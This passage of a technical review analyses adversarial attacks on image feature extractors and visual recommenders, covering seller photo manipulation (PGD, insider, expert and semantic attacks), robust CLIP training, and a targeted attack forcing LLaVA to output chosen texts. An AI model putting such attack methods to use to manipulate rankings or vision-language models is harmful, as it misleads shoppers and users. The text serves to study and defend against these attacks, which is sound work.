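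Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the last layers of robust CIFAR networks on clean pictures. Retraining only the layers nearest the output preserved robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more layers. Most of the robustness was therefore in the layers that produce the features, and a shop that fine-tunes those layers on ordinary product photos could lose it.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, explain mathematically why robustness can carry over. They write the classifier as f(x) = Wg(x), where g is the extractor and W a linear head. For each picture they take the largest feature displacement an attacker can cause,

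max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

and call its average over a set of pictures the adversarial sensitivity score. They then prove that

average rise in loss under attack ≤ L(W) · C · sensitivity score

L(W) measures the size of the head's weights, and C limits how fast the loss can change with the logits. For the usual classification loss, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. The proof assumes a linear head and a loss for which such a C exists, but nothing about how the extractor learned its features.

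Their other theorem concerns a single picture with label y. No permitted δ can change the label if the displacement always satisfies

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

The right-hand side is the distance from the picture's features to the nearest decision boundary. In the two-entry example, this distance is 1 and the displacement is 4, so the condition fails. The label still stays the same because the features move parallel to the boundary. Stable features therefore guarantee a stable label, but the label can also stay the same when the features move far.

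Nern and colleagues tested the theory on a robust ImageNet network from RobustBench, training a new linear head for each of three tasks. They estimated the sensitivity scores by attacking the features, so the true values may be higher.

| New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photos of scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
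| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The score on ImageNet, which the network was trained on, was 1.27, so the features of Fashion-MNIST's small grey clothing pictures moved about 42 times as far as those of ImageNet pictures. Nern and colleagues think the cause is the difference between ImageNet's photographs and tiny pictures enlarged to the same size. Product photos are much sharper than Fashion-MNIST pictures, but many also differ from ImageNet because they have plain backgrounds. A shop would need to measure the score on its own photos, which don't have to be labelled.

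A low score is hard to interpret on its own. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR100 scored only 1.05 on Intel Image, but its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 56.8% under attack, a far larger drop than the ImageNet network's. Its features may lie closer together, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

Fine-tuning the whole network had mixed effects on robustness. It raised the CIFAR100 network's clean accuracy on Intel Image to 90.1% but cut its robust accuracy to 7.5%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet network on CIFAR10 raised robust accuracy from about 16% to 38.4%.

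Robust features can also be more useful than ordinary ones on clean pictures. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained new heads on frozen extractors for 12 tasks. The best robust extractor matched or beat the best ordinary one on every task, scoring 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR10 and 44.24% against 38.52% on types of aircraft. These figures do not measure robustness on the new tasks. For most tasks, the best perturbation budget in training was about a tenth of the best budget for the CIFAR tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the tasks with smaller budgets depend on finer details. A shop that has to tell similar sandals apart might likewise find that a budget large enough to give useful protection makes the features less useful.

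Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that one can approximately reconstruct a picture from a robust network's features. This suggests that a sandal cannot have nearly the same features as a running shoe without looking somewhat like one, which would make the attack by Sabour and colleagues much harder. But this finding does not limit how far the sandal's features can move in other directions.

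### Training the features to stay in place

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removes the classifier from the training objective. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give matching pictures and texts similar feature vectors, or embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a sandal" and picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It can do this zero-shot, that is, without training on those classes.

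TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP using ImageNet's classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it uses only the phrases for those classes, so it can distort features that other classes depend on. They also point out that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so training can change that length arbitrarily. A ranker such as VBPR multiplies the features by learned weights, so a change in length would alter its scores.

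Their own method, FARE, starts from the original network φ_orig and fine-tunes a copy φ to minimise

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The clean picture x is one of the permitted x′, so a low loss means that the new network gives both clean and perturbed pictures features close to those the original network gave the clean ones. Other systems can then use the new network without retraining. In the two-entry example, the shift in φ₂ would add nothing to the classification loss but 16 to this one. Like the stability term in TRADES, the loss needs no labels. Training took two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per picture, and used about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP.

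Schlarmann and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on 13 datasets, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The average accuracies were:

| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At a training budget of 4/255, FARE was about as robust as TeCoA and seven points more accurate on clean pictures. The difference was larger for identifying car models, where FARE scored 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP. TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's labels, did better on ImageNet, scoring 44.3% against FARE's 33.3% at 4/255.

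They also put the robust networks into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's features, and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. They then ran a 10,000-step attack to make it produce each of six chosen texts, using 25 pictures per text. With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with FARE trained at that budget.

FARE's loss covers only one summary vector from the end of CLIP's network, while LLaVA uses many feature vectors per picture from the second-last layer. The protection still extended to the vectors LLaVA uses, which is further evidence that training one set of features can stabilise others computed by the same layers.

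Another test resembles an attack on a shop that combines a public extractor with a private ranker. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA pictures that had been altered to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, which also uses CLIP, but with a different language model. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 on clean pictures to 25.5 on the altered ones. With FARE trained at 2/255 in place of CLIP, it scored 115.9 on the same altered pictures. The attack did not use FARE's gradients, so this was a weaker test than a direct attack.

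None of these tests measures feature displacement. At 4/255, the accuracy of the more robust FARE network fell from 61.1% to 32.4%, so its features moved far enough to change the label of nearly half the pictures it had classified correctly. A smaller movement might be enough to change a ranking.

### Tests on newer encoders

Researchers have since used feature-level training against other attacks. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains the image networks of robot-control models against adversarial patches. Its objective keeps perturbed features near the original clean ones and keeps clean features unchanged. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) again uses text to guide CLIP's adversarial training, this time to improve zero-shot robustness.

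Researchers disagree about whether an extractor inside a larger system can be replaced so easily. *Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that adversarially training SigLIP, an image encoder related to CLIP, would require retraining all of PaliGemma, the larger model that contains it. The LLaVA results suggest that retraining the larger model is unnecessary if the adversarial training preserves the encoder's clean features, although Schlarmann and colleagues did not test PaliGemma.

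The choice of encoder makes a large difference to robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several encoders in LLaVA. With one, the average caption score fell from 100.34 on clean pictures to 5.06 under attack at 8/255, while with another it fell from 87.56 to 38.98.

A larger encoder is not necessarily more stable. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) looks for defects in manufactured objects by comparing each object's features with those of a few normal examples, much as an image search would. It tested its defence on three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, scored 6 to 13 points higher than the larger two at identifying defective objects. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small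 input changes into larger changes in the features. The smallest version also scores highest on clean images, so the attack explains only part of the gap.

Newer training methods do not automatically give robust features either. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tested six encoders with targeted attacks on their features. On one measure, four CLIP encoders with different kinds of robust training had similar results, which differed clearly from those of ordinary CLIP, while SigLIP stayed close to ordinary CLIP at every attack budget. The encoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of robust training. A second measure had almost no rank correlation with the first (0.03), so which encoder looks most robust may depend on the measure.

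### Displacement relative to normal spread

A recommender needs a limit on how far an attacker can move a photo's features, relative to how far apart the features of different products normally are:

relative displacement = largest ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ within the budget / typical distance between products

Suppose an attacker can move a sandal's features by 2 in one extractor and by 0.5 in another, and that sandals are typically 20 apart in the first and 0.5 apart in the second. The relative displacement is 0.1 in the first extractor and 1 in the second, where the attacker can move a sandal's features as far as the typical distance to another sandal. The second extractor is therefore less stable relative to the spacing of its features, even though the absolute displacement is four times smaller.

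Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound that also depends on relative size. Replacing CLIP with a fine-tuned copy changes a picture's cosine similarity to any text by at most 2‖φ − φ_orig‖/‖φ_orig‖, where φ_orig and φ are the picture's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. The same algebra applies when one network is given a clean picture and then a perturbed copy. If the features move by 1, the similarity changes by at most 0.2 when the original vector has length 10 and at most 0.02 when it has length 100.

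The distance against which to compare a feature displacement depends on the attack. If a sandal imitates a running shoe, the relevant distance is between the two categories, but if it imitates a better-selling sandal, the relevant distance is between sandals. That distance is usually smaller, so the same displacement matters more. The recommender experiments measured both feature displacement and ranks, and the effect of a displacement on rank also depends on the ranker's weights.

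A shop can estimate relative displacement by running PGD on the features of its own photos, but this estimate, like measured robust accuracy, is no guarantee against stronger attacks.

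## Did hardened extractors protect recommenders in experiments?

Anelli and colleagues put adversarially trained extractors into several recommenders and concluded that the defence had failed, because altered products often appeared more frequently than in a run on clean photos. Their results support a less definite conclusion. Under the strongest attack, the hardened systems promoted the altered products far less than an undefended system did, and there are signs that the clean runs were a poor basis for comparison. Other researchers have attacked the ranking directly, with much larger effects, but they did not test a hardened extractor.

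### From TAaMR to hardened extractors

Di Noia and colleagues called their version of the seller's attack TAaMR (Targeted Adversarial Attack against Multimedia Recommender Systems). They altered photos with FGSM and PGD, then measured how much of users' recommendation lists the altered products filled. They tested the attack on VBPR and AMR (Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation), which uses VBPR's scoring rule but trains the ranker on perturbed feature vectors. AMR's training gave only partial protection, which left open whether hardening the extractor would work better.

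The study Visual Adversarial Recommendation examined this question. It appeared as the 2020 preprint by Anelli and colleagues, as a conference paper, *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021), and as a chapter of Merra's thesis, which gives the fullest account.

The study used three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Products | Interactions |
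|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 24,379 | 7,371 | 89,020 |
| Amazon Women | 16,668 | 2,981 | 54,473 |
| Tradesy | 6,253 | 1,670 | 21,533 |

The researchers removed products with fewer than five interactions from Amazon Men and those with fewer than ten from the other two datasets. The experiments therefore left out new listings, for which photos matter most.

The study compared ResNet50 extractors given ordinary training, standard adversarial training, or free adversarial training, which reuses each backward pass to save time. Both hardened versions were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The study did not test defensive distillation, although the preprint and the thesis both mention it.

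Each experiment compared a recommender trained on clean photos with a new one trained after the attacker altered the photos of a rarely recommended category. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The thesis omits the larger budget because the hardened networks had trained only for the smaller one. Merra also measured how different the altered photos look, using a network tuned to imitate human judgments of similarity. A score of zero means that two pictures are identical, and no score exceeded 0.03, so shoppers would probably not notice the changes.

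### Category hit ratio and feature loss

The study's main measure is the category hit ratio, or CHR. For one user and a list of K products, the definition is

CHR@K = (1/K) · Σₖ hit(k)

where hit(k) is 1 if the product at position k belongs to the attacked category and 0 if it does not. The published figures are averages over all users.

This formula gives a share, which cannot exceed 1, but the published values go as high as 5.3 for lists of 50. They are also usually two to three times as high for lists of 50 as for lists of 20, whereas a share would stay roughly the same. The figures therefore seem to be the average number of attacked products per list, without the division by K. A hit ratio of 0.64 for sandals would then mean an average of 64 sandals per 100 lists. Merra also reads the figures as counts, but takes a value of 1.31 for suits to mean that every list of 20 contains at least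 one suit. An average of 1.31 does not guarantee that, since some lists could contain several suits and others none.

A related measure gives more weight to products near the top of a list. It generally rose by a larger proportion than the hit ratio, so the promoted products also tended to move up within the lists.

Two other measures describe the effect on the extractor. The success rate is the share of altered photos that receive the target label. The feature loss is the mean squared difference between a photo's features before and after the attack:

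FL = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² / 2,048

It is a squared distance, so a hundredfold drop in feature loss means that the features move a tenth as far.

### The results for VBPR

On Amazon Men, where the attack was meant to get sandals classified as running shoes, adversarial training cut the success rate of PGD at 4/255 from 97% to 18%. It also cut the feature loss by a factor of about 1,100, from 0.0369 to 0.0000334. As a distance, the typical feature displacement fell by a factor of 33, from about 8.7 to 0.26. The study does not report the distances between different products' features, so the displacement relative to those distances is unknown. But it seems unlikely that the hardened extractor placed products 33 times closer together, which it would have had to do to cancel the gain.

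The hit ratios for VBPR look much less favourable to the defence. They are for lists of 20, and the feature losses are in thousandths:

| Attack | Feature loss, ordinary | Hit ratio, ordinary | Feature loss, adversarial training | Hit ratio, adversarial training | Hit ratio, free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.64 | – | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 14.09 | 0.57 | 0.033 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
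| FGSM, 8/255 | 36.32 | 0.61 | 0.266 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 36.88 | 1.09 | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 134.99 | 1.57 | 0.280 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 20.52 | 0.60 | 2.802 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With adversarial training, the hit ratio rose from 0.30 on clean photos to between 0.59 and 0.67 under attack. Anelli and colleagues conclude that the defences protected the classifier but not VBPR. The conference version also warns of "alarming risks" in relying on a hardened network.

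Under the strongest attack, the undefended system had a hit ratio of 1.57 sandals per list, while the system with adversarial training had 0.62, about the same as the undefended system without any attack. A shop choosing between the two extractors would have good reason to prefer the hardened one. The defence looks like a failure only when the hardened system's result under attack is compared with its own result without one.

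VBPR showed the same pattern on the other two datasets. On Amazon Women, PGD at 8/255 raised the hit ratio for T-shirts from 0.44 to 1.45 without a defence. Attacks raised it from 0.51 to between 0.60 and 0.64 with adversarial training, and from 0.34 to between 0.57 and 0.63 with free training. On Tradesy, the same PGD attack raised the hit ratio for suits from 0.41 to 1.70 without a defence, but no attack raised it above 0.57 with either hardened extractor.

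Anelli and colleagues also conclude that an attack's success rate does not predict its effect on the ranking. The results without defenses support this well. On Amazon Men, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the label of 89% of the sandal photos to "running shoe", but the sandals appeared in recommendations slightly less often than before. PGD at 4/255 had a success rate only eight percentage points higher, but it raised the hit ratio from 0.64 to 1.09.

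Their other conclusion, that the effect on the ranking closely follows the feature loss, is only partly true. FGSM at 8/255 and PGD at 4/255 had almost the same feature loss on the ordinary extractor, but FGSM left the hit ratio at 0.61, while PGD raised it to 1.09. The direction in which the features move must therefore matter as well as the distance. PGD recomputes its direction at every step, which may bring the sandals' features closer to those of running shoes.

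### Recommenders that use photos differently

AMR's hit ratio on Amazon Men rose from 0.11 on clean photos to about 0.4 under every attack, even with free training. It should have been the best protected recommender, because both its extractor and its ranker could be adversarially trained. Anelli and colleagues conclude that combining the two defences does not preserve recommendation quality. Merra suggests that AMR's training does not help because it perturbs the features directly, while this attacker perturbs pixels.

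The attacks hardly affected a factorization machine, a general-purpose recommender. On average, the most effective attack changed its hit ratio by less than 9%, compared with 127% for VBPR. Anelli and colleagues explain that their implementation was not designed to handle 2,048 continuous image features. The model was also a very poor recommender, so its stability would be of little use to a shop. The researchers held back each user's most recent interaction as a test, and on Amazon Men the model placed that product in the top 20 for 0.27% of users. Random lists would do equally well, since 20 out of 7,371 products is also 0.27%.

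The thesis adds two recommenders. Attentive Collaborative Filtering, or ACF, scores a product as

s = (p + v)·q

where p and q describe the user and the product as in VBPR, and v summarises the photos of products the user has already chosen. The attacks changed ACF's hit ratio by about 10% at most. Merra attributes this partly to its more detailed image features and partly to its use of each user's earlier choices. The formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that a product's own photo does not appear in its score. An altered sandal photo can affect the ranking only through users who have already chosen that sandal, or through retraining.

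DVBPR trains its own image network together with the ranker instead of using a ready-made extractor, so Merra's attacker had to compute the altered photos on ResNet50 and hope that they would transfer. On Amazon Women, the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the hit ratio from 0.78 to 0.90, but on Amazon Men all three attacks lowered it. Merra tested DVBPR only without a defence, because the two defences were designed for classifiers.

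### Can the clean runs be trusted?

The rise from 0.30 to about 0.6 is the main evidence that hardened extractors do not protect VBPR. Several other figures in the study suggest that the clean run may have differed from the attacked runs in more than the photos. Anelli and colleagues do not draw this inference.

One reason for doubt is that attack strength made almost no difference. On the extractor with adversarial training, the feature loss varied 85-fold, from 0.033 for FGSM to 2.802 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the hit ratio stayed between 0.59 and 0.67. If a tiny displacement were enough to double the number of sandals, one about nine times as large should have had a noticeably different effect.

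The figures for the recommenders as a whole are harder to explain. In the results for Amazon Men below, recall is the share of users whose held-back product appeared in their top 20, and coverage is the number of products that appeared in at least one user's top 20. The figures under attack cover PGD at 8/255 and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Recommender and extractor | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Coverage, clean | Coverage, attacked |
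|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, ordinary | 1.27% | 1.26–1.32% | 1,954 | 1,925–1,951 |
| VBPR, adversarial training | 1.93% | 1.24–1.29% | 1,826 | 1,956–1,990 |
| VBPR, free training | 2.36% | 1.23–1.29% | 1,184 | 1,900–1,992 |
| AMR, ordinary | 3.30% | 3.16–3.33% | 1,586 | 1,488–1,716 |
| AMR, adversarial training | 3.12% | 3.27–3.32% | 224 | 1,429–1,496 |
| AMR, free training | 3.17% | 3.25–3.31% | 402 | 1,420–1,425 |

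With an adversarially trained extractor and unaltered photos, AMR recommended only 224 of the 7,371 products to anyone. After the attacker slightly altered the photos of a single category, that number rose to about 1,450. Anelli and colleagues suggest that adversarial photos add randomness, which helps rarely recommended products. But with the ordinary extractor, PGD at 8/255 moved the features about 22 times as far and raised AMR's coverage only from 1,586 to 1,716 products.

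The same question applies to VBPR's recall. With free adversarial training, it fell by almost half under attack, from 2.36% to about 1.26%. With the ordinary extractor, recall hardly changed, even though the attack displaced the features much more. In each case, the attacked runs with a hardened extractor gave results similar to the undefended system's, while the clean run with that extractor differed.

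The hit ratios for AMR on Amazon Men also fit this explanation. On clean photos they were 0.49 with adversarial training and 0.11 with free training. Under attack they were between 0.39 and 0.44 with both. The same attacks therefore seem to have demoted the sandals in the system with adversarial training, while raising their hit ratio roughly fourfold in the one with free training.

Chance is one possible cause. Training a recommender starts from random values, so two runs on identical photos can produce different rankings. Neither the preprint nor the thesis mentions repeating the training with different seeds. Merra marks most of the differences as statistically significant, but comparing one clean model with one attacked model can show only that they differ, not that the altered photos caused the difference.

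However, chance alone does not explain the VBPR results well. Two hardened extractors and three datasets give six comparisons, and in all six the clean hit ratio was lower than every attacked one. If each clean run were equally likely to fall above or below its attacked runs, this would happen only once in 64 tries. For AMR, the hit ratio rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in three. VBPR may therefore have a real weakness, or the researchers may have processed the clean and altered photos differently in a way that consistently affected VBPR. The clean runs also look less unusual outside Amazon Men, since Merra reports that attacks changed VBPR's average recall by no more than 11% on Amazon Women and Tradesy with the hardened extractors.

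The length of the list can also change the result. With AMR and adversarial training on Amazon Women, the Carlini-Wagner attack made T-shirts rarer in the top 20 but about 22% more common in the top 100.

Comparisons between extractors are also uncertain because the study defines a category as the products that the extractor's own classifier assigns to it, so each extractor may have its own set of "sandals". There is some sign of this in the factorization machine's results. On Amazon Women, its clean lists contained 0.68 T-shirts with the ordinary extractor, 0.46 with adversarial training and 0.32 with free training, even though this recommender seems to make little use of photos. Part of the difference between 1.57 and 0.62 sandals per list could come from counting different products, though probably not most of it. This could also affect the comparison between the two clean VBPR runs on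 Amazon Men, at 0.64 and 0.30.

The study lacks a control in which nothing is attacked. To run one, researchers would train each recommender several times on clean photos, using different seeds, and put unaltered photos through every step of the attack procedure, including saving the files and retraining. Adding random noise of the same size to another set of photos would show whether the direction of the perturbation matters. If the hit ratio for sandals stayed near 0.30 in all these runs, the attack would be the likely cause of the rise. If it was near 0.6, the attack on the hardened extractor would have had no measurable effect. Anelli and colleagues have published their code and data, so another group could run this control.

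### Adversarial item promotion

All the attacks in the study targeted the classifier's label. Liu (2025), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems*, describes attacks that target the ranking itself. Liu and Martha Larson developed these attacks and first published them in 2021 under the name adversarial item promotion.

The experiments used new products with no purchase history, a situation known as cold start. This is a seller's best opportunity for an attack, because a shop could stop sellers from changing a photo once a product begins to attract customers.

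For each user, an ordinary recommender first selected 1,000 products based on past interactions. Liu and Larson added one product that the user had chosen and one new product, and a visual recommender then ranked all 1,002. They repeated this with 1,000 new products, one at a time. The rankers had already been trained, so these were test-time attacks, unlike the poisoning in the earlier study. Each new product faced strong competition because the other products already suited the user's tastes.

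The three attacks require different amounts of knowledge:

- The insider attack uses the ranker's own parameters. Against VBPR, it looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the sum of θᵀEφ(x + δ) over all users.
- The expert attack needs only the extractor. It picks a popular product, which Liu calls the hook, and minimises the distance between the features of the new photo and the hook's photo, much as Sabour and colleagues did with unrelated pictures.
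- The semantic attack needs no access to any model. It puts a picture of the hook into the new product's photo. A photo of shoes might include a pair of best-selling jeans, with a caption suggesting that the two go together.

Liu acknowledges that the insider attack is not very realistic, but it indicates how much damage is possible. The insider and expert attacks had a budget of 32/255, which is four times the largest budget in the earlier study and can leave visible marks. Liu argues that large platforms cannot check every photo by hand, and reports that the attacks do not depend on highly noticeable changes.

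On Amazon Men, with a larger selection of products than in the earlier study, the hook was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans. The new products reached the top five for this share of users, on average:

| Photo of the new product | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| Insider attack | 82.96% | 26.78% | 72.11% | 74.76% |
| Expert attack | 0.36% | 1.50% | 6.46% | 1.85% |
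| Semantic attack | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.81% | 0.07% |

AlexRank is a simple ranker that ranks products higher when their features are close to those of the user's earlier choices. Based on the VBPR figures, an unaltered product reached the top five for about 58 of the 34,244 users. The insider attack raised that number to about 9,200 and the expert attack to about 510.

Other products lost little when a single new product was used to attack the ranking. Products that users had actually chosen reached the top five 1.91% of the time before the insider attack on VBPR and 1.90% after it. With AlexRank, the figure fell more, from 1.87% to 1.40%. Liu notes that several attackers at once would need a separate study.

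The expert and semantic attacks worked less well on Tradesy, where the hook was a grey coat. With VBPR, both raised the share of users from 0.22% to 0.48%, and with AlexRank both slightly lowered it. Liu points out that the coat did not rank very highly. Even a perfect attack on the extractor helps only if the ranker ranks the product whose features are copied highly.

### The defences that Liu tested

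Liu tested adversarial training with AMR, which hardens the ranker but not the extractor. AMR was more vulnerable to the insider attack than VBPR. The attack placed new products in the top five for 74.76% of AMR's users on Amazon Men and 28.58% on Tradesy, compared with 26.78% and 7.83% of VBPR's users. AMR may rely more on photos, since it also gave higher ranks than VBPR did to the products that users had chosen. AMR is trained to withstand small changes to the features, but a pixel change of 32/255 can probably move an undefended extractor's features much further.

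AMR did little against the expert attack either. Under that attack on Amazon Men, new products reached the top five for 1.85% of users, slightly more than with VBPR. The semantic attack failed against AMR on Amazon Men, but on Tradesy it raised that share from 0.13% to 0.47%.

Liu also tested image compression and concluded that it does not remove the danger. Because compression is designed to preserve what a picture visibly shows, it is especially unlikely to affect the semantic attack.

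None of these experiments attacked scores or features with a hardened extractor in place, which would be the most direct test of the defense. Anelli and colleagues hardened the extractor but attacked only its labels, while Liu attacked scores and features but left the extractor undefended. Insider and expert attacks must change pixels to move the features, so adversarial training of the extractor could plausibly make both much weaker. But adversarial training has no obvious way to stop the semantic attack, because the jeans really are in the photo and a robust extractor should detect them.

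## Why can a ranking change when the features barely move?

Adjacent products in a ranking often have nearly equal scores, so a small change in one score can swap their order. A hardened extractor limits how far an attacker can move a photo's features, but the ranker's weights determine how much that movement changes the score. Retraining can change those weights, and an attacker can also alter inputs other than the product's photo.

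### How far one score can move

Suppose the ranker stays fixed and only one photo changes. In the VBPR score, the features φ appear in the visual part θᵀEφ and in the visual bias β′ᵀφ. Together, these terms give each user a single list of feature weights, w = Eᵀθ + β′. If the features change by Δφ, the score changes by

Δs = wᵀΔφ

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

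|Δs| ≤ ‖Eᵀθ + β′‖ · ‖Δφ‖

Without a visual bias, the score can change by at most ‖Eᵀθ‖ · ‖Δφ‖. In the invented sandal example from the first section, which has no visual bias, the user's weights were (0.5, −0.5, 0.25), with a length of 0.75. The altered photo moved the features by (0.9, −0.9, 1.8), a distance of about 2.20. The score could therefore have changed by at most about 1.65, and it rose by 1.35.

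The change in score reaches its limit only if the features move exactly along w. If they move at right angles to w, the score stays the same. With 2,048 features, a movement in a random direction typically changes the score by about one forty-fifth of the limit. This may be why FGSM and PGD displacements of similar size had such different effects on the Amazon Men rankings.

The ranker also ignores some directions in feature space, and these need not be the ones the classifier ignores. With 20 visual traits and the visual bias, the weights of all users together span at most 21 directions. An attacker who knows these directions can concentrate on them, and some may hardly affect the label.

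### How many places a product can gain

If an alteration raises a product's score by Δs, the product passes every competitor that was less than Δs ahead. It cannot move up if the gap to the next product above it is larger than the limit on Δs. A proven limit on feature displacement therefore protects a rank only where that gap is large enough.

Nern and colleagues' condition for a stable label has the same form, with the distance to the nearest decision boundary in place of the gap. Training a classifier pushes pictures away from those boundaries, but training VBPR does not directly widen most gaps in a ranking. VBPR's loss compares a product the user chose with one the user did not. The finished list contains only products the user has not yet chosen, so no term in the loss directly separates two products on that list.

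The gaps can be very small. Take a shop with 7,371 products, as in the Amazon Men dataset, and suppose that one user's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, call this a common assumption. Near position 20, neighbouring scores are then about 0.016 apart on average, and near position 1,000 only about 0.0006. If an altered photo raises one product's score by 0.1, the effect depends on where the product starts:

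| Starting position | Products passed | Rise needed to reach position 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | – |
| 100 | 23 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 1.68 |
| 3,685 (the middle) | 294 | 2.78 |

A product at position 1,000 gains about 150 places but is still far below anything shoppers are likely to see. Only products in positions 21 to 27 could enter the top 20 with a rise of 0.1.

The same small rise matters more when it applies to every user. If a product is equally likely to hold any position in each user's ranking, raising its score by 0.1 for everyone would put it on about 35% more top-20 lists. A rise of about 0.23 would double its appearances. Even that 35% increase could be valuable to a seller, although the product would still be missing from nearly all lists.

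Cohen and colleagues replaced a product's photo with that of the most popular product in its category, and in another test blended a little of the popular photo into the original. Both changes raised products by thousands of places on average, but almost none reached the top 20, so the gains rarely made them more visible. The clothing dataset had 455,412 products. If its scores were normally distributed, a rise of 0.01 standard deviations would lift a product in the middle of the ranking by about 1,800 places, but reaching the top 20 would take a rise of 3.9 standard deviations.

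### How the ranker amplifies small differences

To apply the limit to the Amazon Men experiments of Anelli and colleagues, one has to convert their feature losses into distances. The typical displacement is √(2,048 × feature loss):

| Attack | Ordinary extractor | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4/255 | 5.4 | 0.26 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 8.6 | 0.74 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 8.7 | 0.26 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 16.6 | 0.76 |
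| Carlini-Wagner | 6.5 | 2.4 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which moved the hardened extractor's features furthest, has no fixed L∞ budget, so it could make changes that the training did not cover.

Suppose that a user's weights have a length of 0.38 and that scores again have a standard deviation of 1. PGD at 4/255 could then change a score by at most 0.1 with the hardened extractor and by 3.3 with the ordinary one. The larger change could move a product from the middle of the ranking into the top 20. With equal weights, adversarial training would reduce a serious attack to a minor one. But the shop trains a separate ranker on each extractor's features, so the weights need not be equal.

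A displacement of 0.26 can change a product's score substantially even if it is small compared with the distance between two products. If each of the 2,048 features varies independently between products with a standard deviation of 0.5, two products are typically about 32 apart, because the differences in all the features add up, and 0.26 is less than 1% of that distance. But the standard deviation in any single direction is still 0.5, so an attacker who moves the features by 0.26 exactly along w changes the visual part of the score by about half of its standard deviation. A movement of the same size in a random direction typically changes it by about 1% of its standard deviation.

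Real features are correlated, so these numbers are only an illustration. They do show that the relative displacement from the section on robust features can hide a weakness when a shop measures it over all features at once. A better measure for a ranker is

|wᵀΔφ| / standard deviation of wᵀφ across products

Anelli and colleagues do not report this ratio, so one cannot tell whether 0.26 was too small to matter for VBPR.

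Training can also make the ranker unusually sensitive to a small difference. For each pair of products, He and McAuley's method changes E by an amount proportional to

θ(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

where φ₁ belongs to the chosen product and φ₂ to the other. If the products a user chooses repeatedly differ from the rest in the same slight way, these corrections add up and E comes to give that difference a large weight. For example, one feature might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 but predict purchases well enough to receive a weight of 5. Moving it by 0.1 would then change the score by 0.5. A penalty on large entries in E works against this, and small differences also produce small corrections, so amplification has limits. How strong it becomes depends on the data and the training settings.

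Photos can strongly affect a ranking even when they add little to its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues compared VBPR with the same kind of ranker without images. Images improved ranking accuracy by only 2% on Amazon's electronics, compared with 23% on clothing. They then chose 100 random user-product pairs and altered each product's photo in up to 20 small steps, each changing a colour value by at most one on the scale of 0 to 255. Almost none of the products were in the user's top 20 before the attack. Using full knowledge of the model, the researchers moved the product into the top 20 in 60% of the electronics pairs and 91% of the clothing pairs.

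One explanation is that photos and purchase history often carry the same information. A ranker can then give photos substantial weight without becoming much more accurate, because the two parts of the score usually agree. If an attacker changes only the photo, the purchase history does not correct the score.

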